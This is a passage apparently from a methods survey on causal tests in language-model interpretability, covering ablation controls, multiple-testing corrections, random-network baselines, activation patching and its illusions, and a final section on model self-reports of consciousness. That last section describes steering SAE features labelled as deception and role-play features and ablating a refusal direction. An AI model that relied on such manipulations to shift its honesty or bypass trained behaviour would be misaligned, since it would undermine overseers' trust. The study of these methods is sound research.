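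However, the study used only three random sets, so the formula gives p = 1/4 even if the targeted ablation has a larger effect than all three. The drop is also only one percentage point. With independent samples, each condition would need about 2,500 responses for a drop of that size to reach two standard errors, though this study reused the same prompts and random seeds, which may reduce the number. The paper's conclusion that the features are "specifically and causally involved" is plausible, but three random sets are too few to show how unusual the result is.

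Cho and colleagues paired each feature that responds to a single token with five other features of similar activation, and ablated them at the same positions. Ablating the controls barely changed that token's logit. The single-token features had a larger effect even among the quarter with the lowest activations, so activation size alone doesn't explain the result. The comparison rules out a general effect of removing an active feature. But a feature for another concept wouldn't be expected to affect that token much, so the controls could still matter just as much for other tokens.

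Another kind of control applies the same procedure where it should not change the behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* also ablated a direction in a model where that direction had failed an earlier validation test. If ablating that direction had changed the behaviour, the procedure would have been suspect.

### When accuracy can't change

A good control is little use if the behaviour measure can't detect the ablation's effect. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying sequences right, which is close to the ceiling. If an ablation lowers the probability of the right word from 0.95 to 0.55, that word is still the most likely one, so accuracy doesn't change, but the word's log probability falls by ln(0.95/0.55), or about 0.55 nats.

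Huang also tested the model on adding two numbers between 1 and 20, where it got 0.0% right. Accuracy near a ceiling can still fall if the damage is large, but accuracy of zero can't fall at all, so a researcher who used it to look for side effects on these sums would have found none, whichever head they ablated. For example, if the probability of the right sum fell from 0.001 to 0.0001, accuracy would stay at zero while the log probability fell by 2.3 nats.

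Log probability can also fall without any loss of the ability being studied. The average log probability of the right sum was −7.44 before any ablation, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%, so the model could barely add to begin with. A further fall may only mean that it has become worse at predicting that a number comes next.

The invented team can't compute a log probability for rechecking as a whole, because the model can recheck its work in many ways. The team could instead measure how often the model corrects planted errors, as in the rescue test. This works best on problems where the intact model corrects about half the errors, because the rate can then rise or fall.

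### Comparing the effect with other behaviours

Random controls test whether the chosen component matters more than others, but not whether it matters only for the behaviour being studied. Huang therefore subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the damage to arithmetic mentioned earlier averaged about 0.27 nats per head. For random sets of heads, the difference averaged 0.011 but often varied by more than 0.1 in either direction, giving p = 0.078.

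That result was suggestive, so Huang reran the experiment with 500 examples per task instead of 200, having committed in advance to reporting the outcome. The heads still beat both control distributions on copying, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, less than half the earlier estimate, and p rose to 0.274. Adding examples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't necessarily lower this kind of p-value, because much of the spread among controls comes from real differences between heads. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats and p was 0.001, so the same test can detect a specific effect in a small model.

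A grammar study from May 2026 shows how often features beat random controls without being specific. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for SAE features that detect ungrammatical sentences. They used pairs of sentences that differ minimally, with one sentence in each pair breaking a rule, and selected the features that were more active on the ungrammatical one. If such features lower the probability of bad grammar, ablating them should meet three criteria:

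1. Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than after ablating an equal number of random features.
2. The log probability of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and not significantly more or less than under the random ablation.
3. The ablation favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones, again by more than the random ablation does.

Hardy and Padó tested 13 types of grammatical rule in six models. The first criterion held at some layer for 6 to 13 rule types, depending on the model. All three criteria held together, with statistical significance, for only one rule type in one model, GPT-2 small.

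A result on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 shows why the first criterion isn't enough. At the layer Hardy and Padó report, ablating the selected features raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.263, while ablating random features lowered it by 0.021. But ablating the selected features also raised the log probability of grammatical sentences by 0.229. These features seem to affect the probability of sentences in general, which a random control alone would not have revealed.

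The third criterion is less reliable, because the formula compares the two sentences' log probabilities after the ablation, not how much each one changed. A strong preference the model already had can therefore decide whether features pass. For agreement between determiners and nouns, the ablation raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.185 and of grammatical ones by 0.046, a bigger gap than under the random control. The features still failed, because the grammatical sentences remained more probable. They also failed the second criterion, as most features did, so correcting the formula might not make many more features pass.

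The comparison behaviour can be how the model responds when the situation is reversed. Luo and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user was wrong about a fact and matching prompts in which the user was right. They tested steering vectors in two models, on two measures per model. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, but three fell when the user was right. The vectors may have made the models contradict users more often, whether or not the users were wrong.

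### Choosing and testing on the same data

The feature with the largest measured effect in a sample probably owes part of that effect to chance. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 features and none of them affects rechecking. Random variation will still produce a range of measured effects, and the largest will probably be about four standard errors above zero. Around 1,600 features will reach p < 0.05 in a one-sided test. If the team picks the feature with the largest measured effect and reports that effect from the same data, it will publish a strong result for a feature that has no effect on rechecking.

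One remedy is to choose the feature on one part of the data and measure its effect on another. Huang split the copying sequences in half for this reason, and the 144 heads ranked almost identically by effect in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. Jalal-Kamali's two tests follow a version of this design, and the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. Held-out data reduces the risk of a lucky result, but it doesn't remove a confound. For example, a feature that only detects "wait" will do just as well on new solutions, because they contain the word too.

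Researchers should also choose the layer and strength of an intervention before the final test. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours in four models, choosing strengths that kept the loss on three general ability tests within a set limit. The gains in behaviour carried over well to new data. But only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions when the limit was 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was 3 points. The strict criterion may have caused some of these failures. It required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit, so a setting whose true loss was slightly below 1 point could easily fail.

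The other remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest method, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by that number, so 100 features tested at 0.05 each need p < 0.0005. Holm's method is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one less, and so on, without letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. Luo and colleagues' three comparisons show how this works:

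| Control family | Original p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 0.0031 × 3 = 0.0093 |
| Random within eight directions | 1/321 = 0.0031 | 0.0093 (may not fall below the one above) |
| Swapped labels | 5/321 = 0.0156 | 0.0156 × 1 = 0.0156 |

The preset threshold was 0.01, so the vector passed the first two comparisons and failed the third. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the confidence intervals for steering in each direction at one strength excluded zero, but both adjusted p-values were 0.0549, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

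When researchers run hundreds of tests and can tolerate a few errors, they often use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false results among those they report. Jalal-Kamali used it on 330 comparisons of how different models respond. About 16 would have reached p < 0.05 by chance if the models had all behaved alike. After the correction, 124 remained significant. We would expect no more than about six of those to be false.

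*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* ran five conversations for each question. Conversations about the same question tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent would make the results look too precise. It therefore computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions rather than individual conversations.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

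In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

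An untrained network has learned nothing, so any meaningful mechanism that a method finds in one is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons* demonstrates this by randomising all the weights of BERT, an older language model. Several of the randomised model's internal measurements still correlated with whether a film review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction, and a simple classifier trained on its activations did better than chance.

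Correcting for multiple tests removes the spurious correlations but doesn't explain why the classifier works. In an untrained network, each word still starts with its own vector, and random layers preserve some of the differences between these vectors. A classifier can therefore learn that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews. Similarly, a feature for the word "wait" could exist in a model that has never learned to check anything.

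The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on many randomised versions of the network and use the results as the control distribution. The p-value formula is the same as for random heads, so 20 randomised networks can give a p-value as low as 1/21, just under 0.05. With 100 randomised versions of BERT as the control, the classifiers for film reviews showed no significant advantage at any layer of the trained model, although every layer had beaten random guessing by a wide margin. For parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the control.

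*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem with SAEs. In many settings, SAEs trained on random versions of the Pythia models had features that were about as easy to describe in words as those from the trained models. A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature to compute anything. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that SAEs from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random one on most measures that use labelled examples, so more targeted tests can distinguish the two.

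Untrained networks are less useful as a baseline for the ablation itself, because they write gibberish and so have no rechecking for an ablation to reduce. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests milder alternatives, such as randomising only some of the layers or using a checkpoint from partway through training. For the invented team, the model before its reasoning training would be a natural choice. If the same selection method finds an equally good "self-correction feature" in a model that rarely rechecks its work, the method has probably found a feature that tracks something in the text rather than one that causes rechecking.

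### A steering effect created by pooling

Even with good controls, combining different groups of examples can create an effect that doesn't exist in any one group. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) put an error into Gemma-2-9B-IT's written reasoning and let the model continue. The model ignored the error, corrected it, or followed it to a wrong answer. Jia and Mu then tried to change these responses by steering along a direction that predicted errors, at strengths from −10 to +10.

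An early summary of the results seemed to show a strong effect, with the share of wrong answers rising from 5.3% to as much as 30.3%. The separate groups, each with 66 examples, hardly changed:

| Earlier response to the error | Wrong answers without steering | Wrong answers across all strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 0% | 0% |
| Corrected it | about 0% | 0–3% |
| Followed it | 94% | 88–97% |

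Pooling the three groups equally gives (0 + 0 + 94)/3, or about 31% wrong answers, with or without steering. At the same rates, a pool would have 5.3% wrong answers only if about one example in 18 came from the group that followed the error. The apparent rise therefore came from the mix of examples in the pool rather than from steering. Random directions gave the same pattern, so comparing the learned direction with them would also have revealed the mistake.

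The error rates of 0% and 94% are close to a floor and a ceiling, but Jia and Mu steered both ways along the direction. The group at 0% could have made many more errors and the group at 94% many fewer, so the flat results are fairly good evidence that steering along this one direction had little effect.

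## Restoration and transfer tests, and a full control plan

Even when an ablation has a larger effect than every matched control, it shows only that the model needs the feature for the behaviour under the tested conditions. For example, a feature that represents the numbers in a maths problem might be essential for rechecking a sum but play no part in starting the check. To learn more about a feature's role, researchers have to supply its activation as well as remove it.

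### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when researchers take away the feature's usual activation. It is sufficient if supplying that activation produces the behaviour on an input that would not otherwise show it. Both come in degrees. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measure them with pairs of matched inputs: a target, which tends to show the behaviour, and a comparison, which tends not to. With "gap" for the difference in behaviour between the two in the intact model,

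installation = rise when the comparison receives the target's activation / gap

removal = fall when the target receives the comparison's activation / gap

Suppose the invented team's model rechecks its work after 60% of texts that contain an error and 15% of matched texts that don't, a gap of 45 points. If copying the feature's activation from the texts with errors into the correct ones raises their rate from 15% to 42%, installation is (42 − 15)/45 = 0.6. If copying in the other direction lowers the rate from 60% to 51%, removal is (60 − 51)/45 = 0.2.

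Che and Li used this method to study when models decline to answer questions about things they don't know, such as who directed an obscure film. In each model they built a direction from the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names:

| Model | Gap in declined answers | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 points | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28 points | 0.27 | 0.61 |

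In Llama the direction is nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, while in Gemma it is more necessary than sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain how such mismatches can arise. If either of two features is enough to produce a behaviour, installing one produces it, but removing one doesn't stop it because the other remains. If the behaviour requires both features, removing either one stops it, but installing only one isn't enough.

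The Llama removal figure may be too low, because Che and Li removed the direction at one token in one layer. When they removed a direction for refusing instructions in the same way, refusals fell by 6 points, but removing it at every layer and position reduced them by 45 points.

Groups of components can also be necessary without being sufficient. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied how models that process images and text judge directional relations. In one model, ablating only the top one or two heads reversed its usual behaviour, but no small group of heads could restore that behaviour on its own.

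Sufficiency can also be easy to achieve. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring that neuron alone restores the answer, because its activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Likewise, copying the whole residual stream after the last layer is sufficient to restore any next word, but doesn't show how the model chose it.

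### Putting the activation back

In a restoration test, researchers ablate a component, put its original activation back and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = (damage from the ablation − damage that remains) / damage from the ablation

Restoring the activation everywhere undoes the ablation, so recovery is 1 whatever the component does. The test becomes informative when researchers restore only part of what they removed. If they restore a head's activation only on the question tokens, and the damage falls from 2 nats to 0.4, recovery is 0.8, so the head's main contribution comes before the answer begins.

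Che and Li use a different version, called downstream rescue. They make a change in an earlier layer that alters both the feature and the behaviour, then reset only the feature to its natural value. If the behaviour returns, the earlier change must have acted largely through the feature. Resetting a set of 147 features that help a small Pythia model match verbs to subjects reversed 88% of the effect. Resetting the directions in the table reversed only 26% in Llama and 9% in Gemma, so most of the effect there probably didn't pass through those directions.

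### A June 2026 study of attention heads

Restoration uses an activation from the same prompt, while a transfer test moves an activation from one prompt into another, where researchers can predict how the answer should change. If a head carries the instruction "add", moving its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran ablation, readability, restoration and transfer tests on heads in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. There were 25 prompts of each kind.

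For the ablation screen, Quirke zeroed each head at every position and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell. A head's selectivity was the fall on one kind of prompt minus the largest fall on any other kind. Quirke then chose the five most selective heads for each of the 18 combinations of model and prompt type, and judged 13 of these sets cleanly selective. Some of these judgements are generous. Zeroing Llama's five heads for dates lowered the log probability by 1.21 nats on dates and 0.72 nats on another kind of prompt, yet Quirke counted the set as clean.

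The readability audit used a classifier that assigns an activation to the label whose average activation is closest. From the five heads together, it identified the kind of prompt with 76% to 93% accuracy. Some heads also carried finer detail. From one Llama head, for example, the classifier could tell with 92% accuracy which property of a number the question concerned. But some of the main directions in the heads' activations varied with the wording or the answer rather than with the requested operation.

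Restoration separated heads that matter while the model reads the prompt from those that matter while it answers. In Qwen, restoring head 23.12 at the answer repaired all the damage that ablating it did to arithmetic, while restoring it over the prompt repaired 2%. This head seems to support the right answer's score rather than compute the answer. It isn't specific to arithmetic, since ablating the set of heads it dominates lost about as many exact answers on clock times as on arithmetic.

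For the transfer tests, Quirke matched the prompts' format and options and changed only the operation. Three controls covered other reasons why the source prompt's answer might become more likely:

| Source of the control activation | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| A prompt that asks for the same operation as the receiving prompt | The activation carries general context from its prompt |
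| A prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The activation carries something tied to the answer |
| A random change of matched size | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |

Quirke also required the model's top answer to change, because a small shift in probability shows influence but not a switch of operation. The heads below all looked promising in the earlier tests:

| Head and prompts | Recovery from restoring the prompt positions | Change in log probability of the source's answer |
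|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.0, clock times | 0.82 | +1.209 (same-operation control: +1.338) |
| Llama 0.5, properties of numbers | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama 8.11, comparisons | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama 6.4, comparisons | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 25.12, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Only the Qwen head had a large effect, but the control had a larger one. Moving the activation between two subtraction prompts raised the source prompt's answer more than moving it from an addition prompt did. So the head carried general context, which is not surprising for a first-layer head, whose only input is the prompt's words. The other prompt-side heads and sets that Quirke lists also failed.

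The four tests therefore give different results. A head can be necessary, have readable activations and repair the damage from its ablation when restored, without carrying an operation that works in another prompt. Quirke treats transfer as the strongest of the four tests, and it is the hardest to pass by accident.

But failing the test is weak evidence against a head, because the receiving prompt still contains the word for its own operation and other heads can still read that word. In a separate test, Quirke added a vector known to convey a task. The success rate rose from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The method can miss a real task signal whenever the prompt contradicts it.

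Some heads may also never have encoded the operation. The classifier's high accuracy was mostly in identifying the kind of prompt, and Quirke reports accuracy in identifying the operation only for some heads. That accuracy was 56% for Mistral's date head, hardly better than guessing between "before" and "after", and 4% for its main comparison head. Moving these heads' activations could not be expected to turn "before" into "after" or "largest" into "smallest". The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and most of those results have no confidence intervals.

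### Patches that work through an inactive pathway

A successful transfer can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that patching along a direction can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example is a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

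Unit 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected but always zero. Only unit 3 carries the signal. Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in part of its activation from x = 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

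The last direction combines units 1 and 2. The source activation has a component of 5/√2 along it and the receiving activation has 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0). The difference in unit 1 has therefore activated unit 2, which is never active on a natural input. Judged by the output alone, this patch looks as good as the one on unit 3.

MLP blocks offer plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, a block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used the task where the model has to name the person who receives something. They searched by gradient descent for a direction that encodes which name comes first, once among the neurons of MLP block 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. The figures show how much of the model's preference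 for the right name each patch removed, with more than 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

| What they patched | MLP block 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. We would expect this pattern from an inactive pathway. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after its disconnected part was removed. Here "disconnected" means that three name movers don't read that part, since at least one later component reads each part of the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

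Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this is a fact about how networks represent things, not an illusion. They also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good explanations. In the small network, even unit 3 has a disconnected part. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

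That counterexample works only if the remaining part of the vector is left shorter than length one. Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line that this part spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5 again. But the misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, because the network has a single output and whatever remains of any direction must lie along (0, 2, 1). The small network is therefore useful for explaining the problem, but not for checking whether the test detects it.

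A better objection to the GPT-2 result, from Wu and colleagues, is that the patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for an answer can halve without changing which answer it gives. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a task, so one that accounts for half of the preference is important. Either way, a patch on one direction that works much better than a patch on the whole component is a warning sign. It could mean that the direction uses an inactive pathway, or that two active parts of the component normally cancel each other out.

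Ordinary steering vectors can have the same problem without any search. In an example from Grant and colleagues, a unit is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is above zero, which never happens on natural inputs. Adding the average difference between two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a natural activation of (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The sum is now 0.5, so the unit becomes active, and it alone changes the network's answer.

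Liu and Chen found that searching for a direction makes the problem worse. In models with planted pathways, the search mostly found those pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, the three kinds of planted pathway that push neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successes. Penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search cut this share to below 5% in GPT-2.

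They also developed a check for interventions that have already succeeded. It reruns the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs with the same answer. If the model's preference mostly disappears, the intervention depended on unnatural activity. The check correctly ranked a success that needed a planted pathway against one that didn't 82% to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable for pathways that kept every neuron within its range, and in the larger models it was sometimes worse than chance.

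A simpler precaution is to use activations that the feature takes on real inputs. Gemma declined 33% of questions about unknown names without steering and 79% when steered with a published SAE feature. Che and Li then set the same feature to a high but natural value at the last token of the name, and the share declined rose by 1.5 points, within the noise. Pushing the feature beyond every natural value at that token raised the share by 12 points. The steering effect is real, but it is weak evidence of what the feature does without steering. Natural values don't completely remove the problem, because they can still form unnatural combinations.

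### A control plan for the "wait" feature

The hypothetical team can now test its "self-correction feature" properly. Like Kou and colleagues, it gives the model pairs of partial solutions, one of which contains an arithmetic error. For example, one solution has "17 × 6 = 102" and the other has "17 × 6 = 92". The model continues each text, and people who don't know which condition they are reading record whether the model recomputes the step. The team chooses its settings on half of the pairs and reports results from the other half.

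Each row of the table sets one rival reading against the team's claim that the feature makes the model recheck its work.

| Rival reading | Experiment | Result if the rival is right | Result if the team is right | Strongest claim if the team's prediction holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature only detects "wait" | Token injection, and solutions where the model rechecks without the word | Active after injection, inactive in rechecks without the word | Little response to injection, active in all rechecks | The feature tracks rechecking, not only its vocabulary |
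| Zero is an unnatural replacement | Replace the activation with its value on the matched correct text | Rechecking hardly falls | Rechecking falls | The feature's natural variation affects rechecking |
| Ablation damages the model | Ablate matched features, and test unrelated tasks | Similar damage everywhere | A larger fall, mainly in rechecking | The feature contributes specifically to rechecking |
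| The feature only changes the score of "wait" | Apply a matched logit bias to the intact model | The bias reduces rechecking as much as ablation | The bias reduces it much less | The effect goes beyond the choice of a few words |
| The feature works by making the model write "wait" | The two-by-two design with a word ban, then force the word back in | No further effect under the ban, and the word restores rechecking | Ablation still matters under the ban | Part of the effect doesn't depend on the word |
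| The feature only maintains something that checking requires | Install its natural activation in correct texts | No extra rechecks | Extra rechecks | The activation is enough to start a recheck in these texts |
| The activation carries content from its own problem | Transfer it to unrelated problems | Numbers from the source appear, or sources without errors work equally well | The model rechecks its own last step, only with sources that contain errors | The feature carries a signal to recheck that works across problems |

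A feature that works by making the model write "wait" still causes rechecking, so that reading is a rival only to a direct effect.

The transfer test should be easier to pass here than in Quirke's study, because a correct partial solution contains no explicit instruction against checking that the transferred signal must overcome. The source could be the text with "17 × 6 = 92", and the receiving text a puzzle about people's ages. A general signal would make the model recheck the ages. If the model starts writing about 92 instead, the activation has carried over part of the source problem.

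If ablation has no effect but installation does, the team should test for redundancy with a joint ablation. If neither has an effect, the team has no causal evidence for this feature at the places it tested.

The pairs also limit what the team can claim, because patching finds only components that deal with the difference between two prompts (Heimersheim and Nanda). These pairs test how the model responds to an error, but they don't test why it sometimes rechecks correct work. Hwang and colleagues distinguished a "wait" that revises unfinished reasoning from one that double-checks an answer, so the team should plant errors both before and after the model reaches its answer. If the feature matters only after the answer, "self-correction" is too broad a name for it.

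Suppose the team tests 500 new pairs and gets these results:

| Condition | Texts with an error that the model rechecks | Correct texts that it rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 15% |
| Feature given its value from the other text in the pair | 38% | 21% |
| Matched features given theirs | 58% | 16% |
| Matched logit bias | 52% | not tested |

Removal is 22/45, or about 0.49, and installation is 6/45, or about 0.13. The logit bias accounts for 8 of the 22 points. The team could claim that, on these problems, about half of the extra rechecking after an error depends on the feature, and that the feature's effect on a few words explains only part of this. It couldn't claim that the feature triggers rechecking, because supplying the activation to a correct text rarely does. Rechecking may require both this feature and another that detects the error. The team could test that by installing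 the two together and, as a control, installing the first with a matched feature in place of the second.

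## Self-reports of experience and introspection

Researchers can tell a real recheck from a stray "wait" by planting an arithmetic error and seeing whether the model corrects it, but they have no such test when a model writes that it is conscious. That behaviour consists entirely of words, so an intervention that changes only the model's vocabulary looks the same as one that changes any state the words describe.

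*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for discounting these reports. Models learn from human writing full of descriptions of inner life, so they can reproduce such descriptions whatever is happening inside them. They also play characters, and the same model can play one that claims to be conscious or one that denies it.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a self-report must meet to demonstrate introspection. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must run through the model's activations rather than through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than translate the state directly into words. For example, if a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model write "love" and asks what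 it is thinking about, the answer "I am thinking about love" could meet the first three conditions but fail the fourth. The model may have begun the sentence as it usually would, then added "love" only because the stimulation made that word the most likely.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what, if anything, the direct subjective experience was. Of seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, five described an experience in all 50 trials, and the other two did so in 66% and 96% of trials. In the control conditions, the models wrote about Roman history, generated ideas about consciousness, or were asked the question straight away. They reported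 an experience in 0% to 2% of these trials, except for Claude 4 Opus, which reported one every time it was asked straight away.

The steering experiment used Llama 3.3 70B and six SAE features with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". After the self-referential exercise, Berg and colleagues asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious and told it to answer honestly. In each trial of the main test, they chose two to four features at random and either subtracted their directions (suppression) or added them (amplification). They repeated the steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and on requests for content that safety training discourages.

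| Measure | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious after the self-referential prompt | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Claims to be conscious after the control prompts | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA answers judged truthful | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Violence, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |

Amplifying role-play features produced fewer claims of consciousness, when it should have produced more if those claims were role-play. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They take the TruthfulQA result as a sign that the features affect honesty in general. They don't conclude that the model is conscious, and they accept that it might imitate human self-descriptions without representing this as role-play.

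Berg and colleagues report no truthfulness score for the unsteered model, so their comparison can't show that suppressing the deception features made the model more truthful. With those features suppressed, the judge rated 44% of the answers truthful. If the unsteered score were also 44%, only amplification would have had an effect, and if it were 60%, both interventions would have made the model less truthful. Accuracy about common misconceptions is also weak evidence of accuracy about consciousness, where nobody can check the answers.

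"Suppression" here is also steering, not ablation, so it may push the residual stream to a place the feature never takes it.

### Rival readings of the steering result

The steering may have shifted the model towards "yes" whatever the question. The zeros after the control prompts rule out a shift large enough to turn every answer into "yes", but not a moderate one. Let the gap be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", so that, between these two answers,

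p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

Suppose the gap is 0.76 after the self-referential prompt and −8 after the control prompts, and that steering moves it by 2.42 in either direction:

self-referential prompt, suppression: 0.76 + 2.42 = 3.18, or 96%

self-referential prompt, amplification: 0.76 − 2.42 = −1.66, or 16%

control prompts, suppression: −8 + 2.42 = −5.58, or 0.4%

A constant push would then reproduce both published rates. With 20 trials for each of the three control prompts, it would also have about an 80% chance of producing no "yes" answers to any of them.

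The steering could instead have weakened the denials that companies train into their models. Berg and colleagues tested this with the violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm requests, and suppression left the ratings at or near the minimum. This is fairly good evidence that suppression didn't loosen safety training in general. But a model could learn to disclaim consciousness separately from learning to refuse violent requests, and Berg and colleagues say they can't rule out a partial effect of this kind.

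If an ablation leads a model to claim consciousness by weakening its trained denials, that doesn't make the claims false. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) added the direction for a concept to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Ablating the direction that mediates refusals raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, so the trained reluctance had been suppressing mostly correct reports. Macar and colleagues could check the reports because they knew which trials contained an injection, whereas no trial in the consciousness experiment has a known answer.

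The labels may also misdescribe what the features do when steered, as the label "AI self-disclaimer" did for a feature in Qwen. One of the six features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". Amplifying it should make the model less willing to call itself a machine, yet amplification made the model deny being conscious. The published denials include "I am simply simulating responses" and "My words are a fabrication of awareness". Features that promote words about pretence could produce such sentences, because "simulating" and "fabrication" fit more easily into a denial of consciousness than into a claim to be conscious.

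Checking when a feature is active would help. *Many Are My Names* (2026) did this in a smaller Llama model, for a feature it links to immersive simulation. The feature was active in all the role-play and story samples and none of the ordinary assistant samples. But it was also active in 85% of the continuation controls, so it may mark departures from the usual assistant setting more broadly. A prompt about focusing on focus might well be such a departure.

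Berg and colleagues also use a separate experiment to argue against role-play, in which models described their current state in five adjectives. The answers were more alike across models after the self-referential prompt, with an average cosine similarity of 0.657, against 0.587 to 0.628 in the controls. But one typical set of adjectives was "focused, present, recursive, self-referential, disciplined". The prompt contains "focus", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", so the answers may be more alike because the models borrowed words from it.

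Berg and colleagues do not report steering with random features, or with other features matched on size and activity. They also do not report steering on questions with a known "no" answer asked after the self-referential prompt, or on reversed questions such as "Are you free of subjective experience?", where answering "no" would be a claim of consciousness. A further control would fix the model's first reply and steer only the final answer. Otherwise, steering may change the first reply, and the model may base its final answer on that text.

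### Controls for a bias towards "yes"

Studies of injected concepts have tested the first of these rival explanations much more thoroughly. Lindsey built vectors for 50 words by taking Claude Opus 4.1's activations on "Tell me about" each word and subtracting the average activations for other words. At the best layer and strength, the model reported an injected thought and identified it in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. The same vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no".

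A rise in "yes" answers isn't enough to show that a model has noticed an injected concept. When Lindsey asked a vaguer question, whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

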